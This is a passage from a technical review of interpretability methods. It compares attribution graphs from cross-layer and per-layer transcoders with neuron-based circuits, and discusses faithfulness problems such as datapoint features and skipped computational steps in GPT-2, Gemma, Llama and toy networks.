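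The swap is a stricter test than suppression, because almost any damage can make a model wrong, while the swap had to produce one particular last digit. It also shows that the feature is not tied to the format of the original prompts. In another graph, for (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer 9 but also fed later features that used 9 as an intermediate result in computing 27. Lindsey and colleagues call that graph suggestive.

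Hand-picked cases could make the method look better than it is, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph and measured how much each later feature changed. The ranking of these effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking of influences in the graph, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse. However, both rankings ignored signs, so the correlation doesn't measure whether the graph correctly identified which features strengthen others and which weaken them.

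Some of the researchers' choices made success more likely. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect, so they had to push it to a negative multiple of its usual value. They suspect such large pushes are needed because the features capture only part of each mechanism. They also generally changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers, and reported the layer where the effect was largest. They describe the validation as very coarse compared with a graph's detailed predictions.

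Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method, and the review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues collects their work. Arora and colleagues repeated one of the Claude case studies with neurons instead of transcoder features and got analogous results, which supports the finding but not the need for transcoders.

### A test against a partly known circuit

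Nobody has independently established how Claude adds, so these studies could compare a graph only with the model's behaviour. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a test on a task for which other researchers had already worked out much of the circuit in GPT-2 small, which let Goodfire compare a graph with the known part of that circuit.

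In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at the two digits it predicted next. On average, GPT-2 assigned years after the start year a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than that of the remaining years.

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit by feeding chosen parts of the network a version of the sentence whose start year ended in 01 and checking how the prediction changed. They found that several attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, where MLP layers 8 to 11 raise the scores of later years. This is clearest in layers 9 and 10. Their outputs form a triangle on a grid of start years against possible end years, because they raise the scores of exactly the end years greater than the start year.

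When only this circuit received the true start year, GPT-2 kept 89.5% of its original performance. When only the rest of the network received it, GPT-2 gave invalid years more probability than valid ones, with a score of −36.6%. These results support the circuit well at the level of heads and layers, but they don't give a complete formula like the one for modular addition.

Goodfire trained a CLT for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens of web text, with 49,152 features in each of the 12 layers, or 589,824 in total. Its L0 was 79 and its token accuracy was 59%, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's results. Goodfire built the attribution graph from a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs, then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years to see what those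 features did.

Some of the results matched the known circuit. Many features in the graph led from the token "11" to the end of the sentence, concentrated in the later layers. The most influential group favoured large numbers. In ordinary text, the feature with the strongest edge to the answer 18 responded to later years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. Goodfire found this without the laborious experiments that Hanna and colleagues had needed.

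The individual features fitted less well. These are five of those that Goodfire selected by hand:

| Feature | Start years on which it acts | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all, with little variation | Above 12, and especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | The same low range |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

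Feature 425104 would promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Feature 349410 looks like a special case for one year, and 402486 seems to hinder the task. The parity feature, 399423, has no clear counterpart in the earlier study. In ordinary text, it was active on the "and" of "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests it represents opposites in general.

Goodfire offers several possible explanations. Its measure ignored interactions between features. The measure had been developed for transformers and may not work for CLTs, whose features write to several layers. Choosing features from one prompt may also have included distractors that averaging over many prompts would have removed. This last explanation fits feature 349410 particularly well. Every feature on the list had to be active for 1711, so narrow features around 11 were bound to be overrepresented, and there may be similar ones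 for other years. In ordinary text, feature 349410 was active before many numbers below 30, so it had not simply memorised the year 1711.

The first explanation can be taken further with Goodfire's own formula. For start year y and end year t, the measured effect of feature f is

$$\text{effect}_f(y,t)=a_f(y)\,g_f(t)$$

where $a_f(y)$ is the feature's activation and $g_f(t)$ is its fixed effect on the score of year t. The start year can make the feature stronger or weaker, but it cannot move the point at which the feature switches from suppressing years to promoting them. The same is true of a neuron. Only a sum over many units, active for different start years and with different switching points, can produce the triangle that Hanna and colleagues found.

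A feature with a narrow range may therefore be part of the mechanism, like two of the three active features in the worked graph for 20 + 100, which lowered the score of the right answer. Goodfire examined features one at a time, but a fairer comparison would add up the features in each layer and check whether the total forms a triangle. Goodfire also reported no interventions on GPT-2, so it tested the graph as a source of hypotheses but did not go on to check those hypotheses by intervening on the model.

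Dunefsky and colleagues had already analysed this circuit with per-layer transcoders and got a cleaner result. On a single prompt, the most important paths ran through attention head 1 in layer 9 to features in MLP layer 10, as in the original study. They also ran 100 prompts, one for each two-digit start year, and ranked the layer-10 features by how much their activation varied. The top three were active for start years in certain ranges and promoted the years that followed. The features that contributed most to them responded to two-digit numbers, which make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

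Dunefsky and colleagues also compared these features with neurons by keeping only the top k of either in layer 10. With fewer than 24 units, the features performed better. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop in performance, apparently because it raised the scores of all years about equally, and performance improved when they removed it. Even then, the transcoder did not recover the original model's full performance.

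Dunefsky and colleagues chose features by how much they varied across start years, so their method would have excluded a feature like 425104, which barely varies. This supports Goodfire's suspicion about using a single prompt but doesn't prove it, because the two studies also used different kinds of transcoder and Dunefsky and colleagues focused on one layer.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

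An intervention can show that a feature matters to the original model, but it is much harder to show that the model computes that feature's contribution the way the graph describes.

The swap that changed 1995 to 1998 cannot distinguish a lookup table from a rotation. The graph describes a lookup table, with one feature for last digits 6 and 9 and another for 9 and 9. If Claude instead added last digits by turning around a circle with ten marks 36° apart, 6 would be at 216° and 9 at 324°. Their sum would be 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is mark 5. For 9 and 9, the sum would be 648°, a full turn plus 288°, which is mark 8. A transcoder could divide this circle into pieces and assign a feature to each pair of digits. Replacing one feature's output with the other's would then still change the last digit from 5 to 8.

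The problem is clearer in the modular-addition network, where the lookup table would definitely be wrong. If the same experiment were run with the 6,441-feature table described earlier, suppressing the feature for 20 and 100 would remove the MLP output that favours 7. Replacing it with the feature for 20 and 101, at its usual activation, would supply the output for a sum of 121, and the network should answer 8. Both results would match the graph, although the network contains no such table. These results are derived rather than measured, but the derivation requires only that each feature write the correct MLP output for its pair.

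These interventions test what a feature writes to the network. The table is wrong about how the network gets from 20 and 100 to that output. A researcher could expose the error by moving the MLP layer's input in small steps from its value for 20 + 100 towards its value for 20 + 101. The network's output should turn gradually away from 7, because the angles on its circles change gradually. The table's output could only favour 7 more or less strongly, until the input came close enough to another stored pair for a different feature to take over.

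Ameisen and colleagues ran a general test of this kind on their 18-layer research model. They made the same changes, including some in random directions, to the original and to the local replacement model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew considerably with each further layer, and the largest CLTs were, if anything, slightly less faithful than smaller ones. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors partly explain why the sizes of the effects diverged so much. The modular-addition network has no normalisation and only one MLP layer, so neither problem would arise there, and a researcher could repeat the comparison for all 12,769 inputs.

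## The case that a sparse replacement can reach the answer another way

A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it gets from input to output by the same steps as the original network. Olah argues that faithfulness became a serious concern when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders, and he admits he underestimated the change at the time.

A sparse autoencoder only describes what a layer's activations contain. An accurate and readable description cannot mislead anyone about those contents, although it may be a poor guide to what the network does with them. A transcoder replaces a calculation. Each of its features might respond to one understandable thing, and its output might be almost perfect on the training data, even though it calculates that output differently from the network. The two could then give different answers on unusual inputs.

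A transcoder can stray only so far from the original model's method, because it has to predict each layer's output after a single nonlinear step. Olah points out that two sorting programs that had to hold the same data in memory after every step would probably have to be the same program. But a single step still leaves some room for a different method, and he built a small example to show this. He asks readers to treat his note like a colleague's early results at a lab meeting, and to hold all of its claims with low confidence.

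### A memorised point in an absolute-value network

The original network in Olah's example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It needs two ReLU neurons for each number:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

This is the network's whole mechanism, so we know what a transcoder trained on it should learn. Each number in the training data was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. With a tanh sparsity penalty like the one for CLTs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these features. A plain penalty on total activation gave messier results, with duplicate features.

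Olah then made a fixed share of the training inputs identical. The repeated input, p, has a 1 in each of its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new kind of feature, which adds this to the output:

$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(s\,p\cdot x - b)$$

Here s sets the size of the encoder and b is a threshold. On the repeated input, $p\cdot x$ is 3, so with s = 1 and b = 2 the activation is 1 and the feature outputs p, the correct answer. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. It would be a good feature if the original network had memorised p, and language models probably do memorise some passages. But the absolute-value network processes p like any other input, so the feature describes something that happens only in the transcoder.

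The three ordinary features for those positions had also changed so that they stayed off when the input was p. For example, an encoder of (1, −½, −½) would pass on the first number when the other two are zero, but give 0 on p.

The sparsity penalty explains why such a feature is worth learning. On p, the ordinary solution has three active features and the new one has one, so each appearance of p avoids the penalty on about two features. The average reduction is proportional to how often p appears, multiplied by the weight of the penalty. This agrees with Olah's finding, from varying both quantities, that their product determined whether datapoint features formed. The feature also does little damage on other inputs because, with the values above, it is active only if the first three numbers add up to more than 2, which happens for at most one random input in 48.

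To measure memorisation, Olah compared a feature's output on p with what an ordinary feature could explain. If o is that output and $\hat{p}$ is p scaled to length 1, the score is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(o\cdot\hat{p} - \max_{j\le 3} o_j\Big)$$

The datapoint feature outputs 1 in all three positions, so it scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73. An ordinary feature outputs 1 in one position and scores 0. Olah calls the measure crude, and it also requires knowing p in advance.

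### Matching the Jacobian

The two mechanisms give the same outputs at p but different outputs near it. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the absolute-value network lowers its first output to 0.9 and keeps the other two at 1, while the datapoint feature lowers all three to 0.9. With the encoders from the example above, the ordinary features would add back only 0.05 to the second and third outputs.

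The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three positions at p, the original network and the datapoint feature (with s = 1) have these:

$$J_{\text{original}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad J_{\text{datapoint}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the second matrix, every output depends on all three inputs, although two of them should be irrelevant.

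For a layer of ReLU neurons, the Jacobian is the same $W_{\text{out}}\,D(x)\,W_{\text{in}}$ that makes MLP layers hard to trace. Olah considers it a better basis for comparison than the weights. Reordering a layer's neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not what the layer does or its Jacobian. Across many inputs, the Jacobian also reflects which neurons are active together.

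He therefore added a term to the transcoder's training loss that penalises any difference between its Jacobian and the original layer's:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. Computing both matrices for every training input would take a lot of computation. Multiplying them by a random vector v and comparing the results gives the same quantity on average, up to a constant, with far less computation. With this term, which Olah calls Jacobian matching, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the ordinary features for the first three positions were still slightly wrong.

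A transcoder could lower this penalty without becoming faithful. Olah's worry is about features that are barely active but have a large effect on the Jacobian. It is possible to construct such a case for p. Keep the datapoint feature, and for each of the first three positions j add a feature that contributes

$$(e_j-p)\;\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-0.99)$$

where $e_j$ has a 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. On p, each of these features has an activation of only 0.01, so together they lower the three outputs from 1 to 0.98. But they correct the Jacobian completely, because a small activation can have a large slope. Under a penalty on total activation (scaled by decoder length), this costs about 1.77, compared with 3 for the honest solution. A penalty that counted active features would prefer the honest solution, which has three active features instead of four.

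The tanh penalty is closer to a count of active features, and Olah found that it helped significantly. He also suggests penalising each active feature by the product of its encoder and decoder lengths. In the constructed case, that penalty would be about 7.2 for the unfaithful features and 3 for the faithful ones.

A perfect match may be the wrong goal for a language model. Researchers suspect that such models use superposition, storing more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons that also serve other features. If one feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah would expect the Jacobian to have one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones from the other features those neurons serve. A transcoder that reproduced the weak directions would be copying side effects of how the model stores features. Olah doesn't say how close the match should be,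 and no experiment on a toy network without superposition could settle that.

Sparsity also limits how closely a transcoder's Jacobian can match the original, since it cannot have more independent directions than the transcoder has active features. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues try to get around this limit in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, using a replacement whose active units each apply a whole linear transformation instead of writing one direction. They were partly responding to the lookup features for two-digit addition, such as the one for last digits 6 and 9. They consider the lookup description accurate in a sense, but think it misses the geometric way the model may represent numbers. Transcoders have generally matched the original Jacobian poorly in language models, and the new replacement matched it more closely.

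Olah distinguishes unfaithful descriptions from ones that are faithful but needlessly complicated, such as a description that cuts one smooth structure into many small pieces. He is more concerned about unfaithful descriptions, because researchers can still learn true things from a faithful but complicated one.

### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

A CLT can stray further from the original model's computation than a transcoder can, because a CLT feature that reads from an early layer can write the output of a later layer and skip the steps in between. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening in a network with hand-set weights.

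The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and AND is true when both are. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, so there are 16 possible inputs. The first layer has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} e&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1) & f&=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)\\ g&=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1) & h&=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)\end{aligned}$$

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which combines these results:

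$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are both 1, so i is 1. If the values differ in only one of the pairs, the sum is 1 and i is 0. The inputs, the four intermediate results and the output each have their own non-overlapping direction in the residual stream.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. It reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly. With enough pressure towards sparsity, however, it never activated its second-layer features, and its first-layer features wrote the second layer's output directly.

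The CLT used eight features, which together worked as a lookup table. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and each set the intermediate results and the final output at once. The other four responded when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the matching intermediate results. A graph from this CLT would show the inputs leading to the answer in one step. In the real network, the answer depends on e, f, g and h, and the computation fails if the connection between the layers is cut.

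Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but their second-layer features read only from e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. Both kinds of transcoder had the same data, which suggests that the cross-layer decoders caused the difference.

Lange and colleagues attribute the result to sparsity measures that rise little or not at all when an active first-layer feature also writes to another layer. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the original method needs three active units (e, g and i), while a lookup needs one. A TopK transcoder counts only active features, so extra decoders don't affect the count. The usual CLT penalty does depend on decoder length, but it combines all of a feature's decoders into one vector. Adding a second decoder of length 1 to a first therefore raises the combined length from 1 to √2, not 2, and tanh then flattens the increase.

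Suppose a strongly active feature writes to one layer and has a penalty of tanh(2), or 0.964. If it writes equally strongly to a second layer, the penalty rises to tanh(2√2), or 0.993, an increase of 0.029. Using a separate feature for the second layer, as the faithful solution does, would instead add another 0.964, about 33 times as much.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

By the same reasoning, a CLT trained on a language model should do much of its computation in early layers. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, using 10,000 features per layer, with about 12 to 15 active on average. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained comparably had similar numbers of active features across layers, so the CLT's uneven distribution does not simply reflect GPT-2's activations.

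They also compared graphs from existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, on a mix of memorised passages, their own prompts and random text. In the graphs from per-layer transcoders, each layer contributed about equally to the most likely next token. In the CLT graphs, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

Both patterns fit the theory, but they would also appear if the CLT were working as intended. A CLT is meant to represent repeated information once, at the layer where it first appears, which shifts activity towards the early layers. So a feature that actually persists through ten layers looks much like one that skips nine steps.

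An experiment on the original model can show whether the later layer only strengthens what the earlier one wrote or uses it to compute something new. If a researcher blocks the later layer from reading the earlier layer's output, the model's behaviour should survive in the first case and break in the second. Checking whether the two layers write in different directions would also help, because amplifying does not require a new direction. Lange and colleagues made this argument for the Boolean network, where each value has its own direction and blocking one is trivial. They did not run the equivalent test throughout a language model.

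Their most detailed case is the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" in the MIT software licence. In Gemma, the per-layer transcoders had two groups of features active just before "sell". One promoted forms of the word, such as "sold" and "selling". The other was active on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more verbs in that tense. The transcoders' graph suggested that Gemma combines general grammar with a small memorised correction. The CLT's graph had no counterpart to the verb features. Its "sell" features connected mainly to the first two layers, which made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

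To test the verb features, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the verb-list prompts and none of the controls. Setting the features to a negative value made Gemma continue with "selling" instead of "sell", and this kind of change also worked on a licence they had made up.

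This is good evidence that Gemma's output depends on something general about verb tense, which the CLT's graph left out. It is weaker evidence about how Gemma computes this, since steering mostly tests the effect of a feature's output. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right about this passage and that the per-layer transcoders could have invented the intermediate step. Another possible reading is that the CLT just happened to miss one feature. They reply that the training loss makes such misses systematic, but this one example is not enough to show that, and they planned to study further cases.

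Shabalin and Piotrowski found a pattern in two open-source CLTs that might be related. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its weights tended to resemble any single neuron's, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer. They take this as preliminary support for the concern about CLTs. But a feature that correctly summarised several neurons in several layers would also not closely resemble any one of them.

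### Does a skipped step matter if the answers agree?

Critics of the Boolean experiment have asked why it matters that the CLT skips a step. They suggest that if its answers are right for every input, it might be a good account of what the network does. On this view, faithfulness matters only when an unfaithful account makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and the experiment should have tried inputs other than 1 and −1.

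A simplified version of the CLT's shortcut shows what such a test would find. It replaces the second-layer neuron with four features that read the inputs directly, one for each true combination:

$$i'=\sum_{\pm,\pm}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\big)$$

For (1, −1, 1, −1), one of the four gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and the others give 0. The weights here are chosen for clarity and are not the ones that Lange and colleagues found in training. The original and the shortcut then compare as follows:

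| Test | Original output | Shortcut output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, −0.9, 0.8, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1), with e removed before the second layer | 0 | 1 |

The second row is typical. The two outputs are exactly equal, but for different reasons, as long as all four inputs stay between −1 and 1. New inputs expose the shortcut only if at least one falls outside that range. The last row needs no unusual input, because the researcher changes the network halfway through.

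So the critics are right that predictions can test many claims about mechanism, but those predictions have to include what happens when someone changes the inside of the network. Someone who used the CLT's graph to decide where to edit the original network would wrongly expect removing e to have no effect on the answer. The shortcut would be enough for someone who only wanted to predict outputs on ordinary inputs.

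Lange and colleagues take the stricter view that a circuit is unfaithful if it leaves out real steps, no matter how well it predicts the network's outputs. Repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school give the same product for every pair of whole numbers, but a description of one would be a false description of the other. This view seems right when the question is how a network works, which a graph is supposed to show. But it makes faithfulness harder to test, because no number of matching outputs would be enough to establish it.

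They also suggest ways to make the shortcut less attractive. One is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, such as the next five. This would prevent the longest shortcuts, though not those within the five layers, and training would take less compute. The change they consider most promising is to measure the length of each of a feature's decoders separately and add the lengths up, instead of measuring the decoders as one long vector. Two decoders of length 1 would then count as 2.

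A method described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread for comparing two models already adds decoder lengths in this way, and it encourages features that belong to only one model. But it uses a plain penalty on total activation, whereas in a CLT the sum would sit inside tanh. For the strongly active feature above, that changes the penalty from 0.993 to tanh(4), which is 0.999, so a second decoder would still add almost nothing to the penalty. To penalize the second decoder properly, one would have to apply tanh to each layer's decoder separately and add the results, which gives 1.93.

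This may explain why one researcher who trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with summed decoder lengths saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Summing the lengths also made decoder lengths vary more, which made the penalty harder to tune. A single informal trial does not rule out the idea, and the researcher did not test the version with a separate tanh for each layer.

### The two failures in modular addition

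The modular-addition network has only one MLP layer, so a CLT has no step to skip, and a good graph of the network wouldn't be evidence that CLTs lack this weakness. Testing for the weakness would require a network with at least two MLP layers, where the second needs something the first computed. Researchers know less about such networks. Few of the ones Zhong and colleagues trained passed their test for using circles, and one that passed might still do all its multiplication in one layer.

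Datapoint features need only one layer. Training a transcoder on ten million randomly chosen examples of modular addition would use each of the 12,769 input pairs about 780 times. Both of Olah's conditions would therefore hold, since every input is repeated and the training method encourages sparsity.

But Olah's experiment had one favoured point among random inputs that hardly ever recurred. In modular addition, all pairs recur equally often, and he did not test that case. A rough calculation suggests that a transcoder might or might not learn datapoint features there. In Olah's example, the favoured point made up 5% of the data and a datapoint feature saved two active features, for an average saving of 0.1 active features per input. With uniform attention, 20 + 100 and 100 + 20 give the MLP layer the same input, so one datapoint feature could serve 2 of the 12,769 pairs. If it replaced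 about 256 active copies of neurons, the average saving would be 0.04. If five features per frequency were enough for a faithful transcoder, as in the worked graph for 20 + 100, only about a dozen would be active and the saving would be more than twenty times smaller. These numbers leave out differences in scale between the two networks, which affect how much reconstruction error a saving could outweigh.

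Whether a feature can single out a datapoint also depends on where the point lies. Olah's p lies at a corner of the range of possible inputs, so a feature with a threshold can separate it from all the others. The same is true of each of the 16 Boolean inputs, which are the corners of a four-dimensional cube. In modular addition with uniform attention and fixed thresholds, the midpoint argument rules out datapoint features of Olah's kind for all but the 113 pairs of equal numbers.

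The closest evidence on equal repetition comes from an older study of networks that were not transcoders. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to compress lists of 10,000 numbers into two numbers and then reconstruct the lists. Each training example appeared equally often. Networks trained on few examples gave each one its own direction, while those trained on many learned five of the underlying features instead. So networks can form datapoint features even when no example appears more often than the others.

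The outcome there seems to have depended on how often each underlying feature appeared. In a follow-up published with Henighan and colleagues' work, Adam Jermyn varied how rare the features were and found that networks switched to general features once each one had appeared about ten times. In modular addition, every number appears in 225 pairs and a typical neuron is active on about half of all pairs, which by this rule would favour general features. The rule may not carry over to a transcoder, though, because Jermyn's networks had too little room to store everything and no penalty on active features, whereas a transcoder has spare room and a penalty that rewards memorising.

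There is some direct evidence that transcoders can recover known features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained them in a controlled setting where the true output directions were known. The transcoders' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, against 0.47 for sparse autoencoders, and transcoders did better across several training methods and random starts. Fitting a layer's function therefore seems to recover features better than fitting its activations alone. But 0.71 is well short of 1, even though the transcoders' normalised reconstruction error was only 0.01, so a very low error did not guarantee the right features.

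In modular addition, comparing Jacobians would expose a lookup table even if it had no reconstruction error. In an idealised network with uniform attention and five equally strong frequencies, ignoring constants, the MLP layer receives the average position of the two numbers on each circle and doubles its angle. Moving the average outwards makes the output grow, and rotating it turns the output twice as far. Each circle therefore gives the Jacobian two independent directions, with strengths 2/3 and 4/3 in the units of the integral that Yip and colleagues used, so five circles give it ten.

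The table has one active feature, so its Jacobian has one direction. A small change in the input can make the stored output stronger or weaker but cannot turn it. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians works out as

$$\frac{2/3}{\sqrt{5\left((2/3)^2+(4/3)^2\right)}} = 0.2$$

on every pair where the MLP layer's input is not zero. Copied neurons would score 1. No transcoder with a single active feature could do better than 0.4, and an exact match would take at least ten active features. Training a transcoder on this network with and without Jacobian matching would therefore be a direct test of Olah's proposal, as long as the researcher allowed it enough active features to succeed.

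## The case for reading neurons directly

Drawing the graph from the network's own neurons avoids the risk of an unfaithful replacement. Researchers turned to learned features because neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because earlier comparisons had measured the MLP layer in the wrong place.

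### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues' main test was on grammar. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, had to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers", where "like" is right and "likes" is wrong. They ranked the model's units by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top few and set all the others to their average values. If the kept units form a good circuit, the model still prefers the right verb. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit's units to their average values and keeping everything else, which should destroy the preference.

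Earlier comparisons used the layer's output. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, before the output weights mix them, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the nonlinear function, which makes individual neurons significant in a way that the output's coordinates are not.

SAE features still gave somewhat sparser circuits until Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated each unit's effect. Much like circuit tracing, the new method, RelP, treats attention weights and other nonlinear parts as constants and takes a single backward pass. About 200 neurons were then enough for a nearly perfect score in both directions, which made neurons about as sparse a basis as SAE features. The comparison did not include transcoders, and it covered only four simple sentence patterns. Connections were less sparse than neurons, and preserving just over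 80% of the preference took about 100,000 edges, far too many to read.

Tracing picked out 257 neurons for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues selected 23 of them by hand, which fell into six groups like those in the Claude study, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the strength of any group except the one for "state" changed Llama's top answer. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made Llama name the capitals of other states.

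They also traced 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the sum, they found at least one neuron whose contribution to the output reliably separated sums ending in that digit from all others. As a check, they looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found one neuron for 2 and one for 5, both divisors of 10, and none specific to any other number. So at least in Llama, units like Claude's "sum = _5" feature can be found without a transcoder.

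*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from Tigges and colleagues for a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group neurons, and for developers of new sparse dictionaries to routinely compare them with neurons.

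### Neurons inside transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that transcoder graphs and neuron graphs often contained much the same units. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to see how many features were copies of single neurons.

Neurons in these models are more complicated than ReLU neurons, because each one multiplies two readings of the input x:

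$$a_i = \sigma(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's two input directions, and σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron responds mainly to the direction $u_i+g_i$ when its activation is strongly positive, and to $u_i-g_i$ when its activation is strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

They compare each transcoder feature's encoder with these input directions, and its decoder with the neurons' output directions. If both cosine similarities exceed 0.6 or 0.7 for the same neuron, they call the feature a neuron feature. The threshold is a choice, but in most of the transcoders these features form a visibly separate cluster.

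Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active much more often than other features. In one transcoder for the smallest Gemma model, they made up 5.9% of the features but 57.9% of activations at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. With the 0.6 threshold, their share of activations at that depth ranged from 38% to 83% across transcoders. With the 0.7 threshold, their share averaged over the second half of each model ranged from 14% to 59%. Neuron features therefore account for roughly half of late activity in many transcoders, but the share depends on the threshold and the model. In attribution graphs, they made up at most about a third of the nodes in early layers.

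### Testing the remaining features

A transcoder starts from random weights, so a feature that reflects something in the network should reappear when training starts from different ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed, and counted the features with a close match in the other run:

| Features in the dictionary | Matched in the other run | Neuron features | Both |
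|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features reappeared. They made up most of the matched features in the first two rows and just under half in the third. Enlarging the dictionary from 256,000 features to a million added very few stable features. The final count of 22,000 is close to the 20,480 units the layer's neurons provide when each sign is counted separately.

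JumpReLU transcoders did not fit this pattern. One with 262,000 features had about 13,000 neuron features, but 67,000 features reappeared when it was trained with another seed, so at least four-fifths of its stable features were not copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski cannot explain these other features. Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU transcoders for circuit tracing, so this is a serious gap in the argument.

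A second test compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the original layer's. The transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of each active feature's decoder direction multiplied by its encoder direction. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Neuron features alone scored about the same, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. Keeping only the layer's most active neurons, which requires no training, did as well or better in late layers.

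Features that copy neurons have an advantage in this test because the original Jacobian is a sum over neurons. If Olah is right that some of the Jacobian's weak directions are side effects of superposition, a good feature need not match them. Even so, a score of 0.05 is little evidence that the other features respond to small changes in the input as the layer does.

The directions of many of those other features may be partly due to chance. In TopK transcoders, their encoders had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, compared with about 0 for neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a transcoder whose encoders started at neuron directions. The share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. Two very different dictionaries can therefore have almost the same training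 loss. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most features that were ever active had moved far from their starting values, so this explanation does not apply to that version either.

### Addition in Llama

The most relevant case study for modular addition is of the layer 18 MLP in Llama 3.1 8B, where Feucht and colleagues had identified 28 neurons that matter for addition. These neurons write mainly to a 16-dimensional part of the residual stream, in waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that do the same job.

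They selected features by how much of the decoder direction d lies in that 16-dimensional subspace:

$$\omega(d)=\frac{\lVert R^{\top}d\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. A score of 1 means that the feature writes only to that subspace. A random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would typically score about 0.06. The cutoff was 0.4, the same as for the neurons. It selected 50 of 262,144 features in one transcoder, 48 of 32,768 in another and 87 of 131,072 in a third. These features covered the same periods as the neurons.

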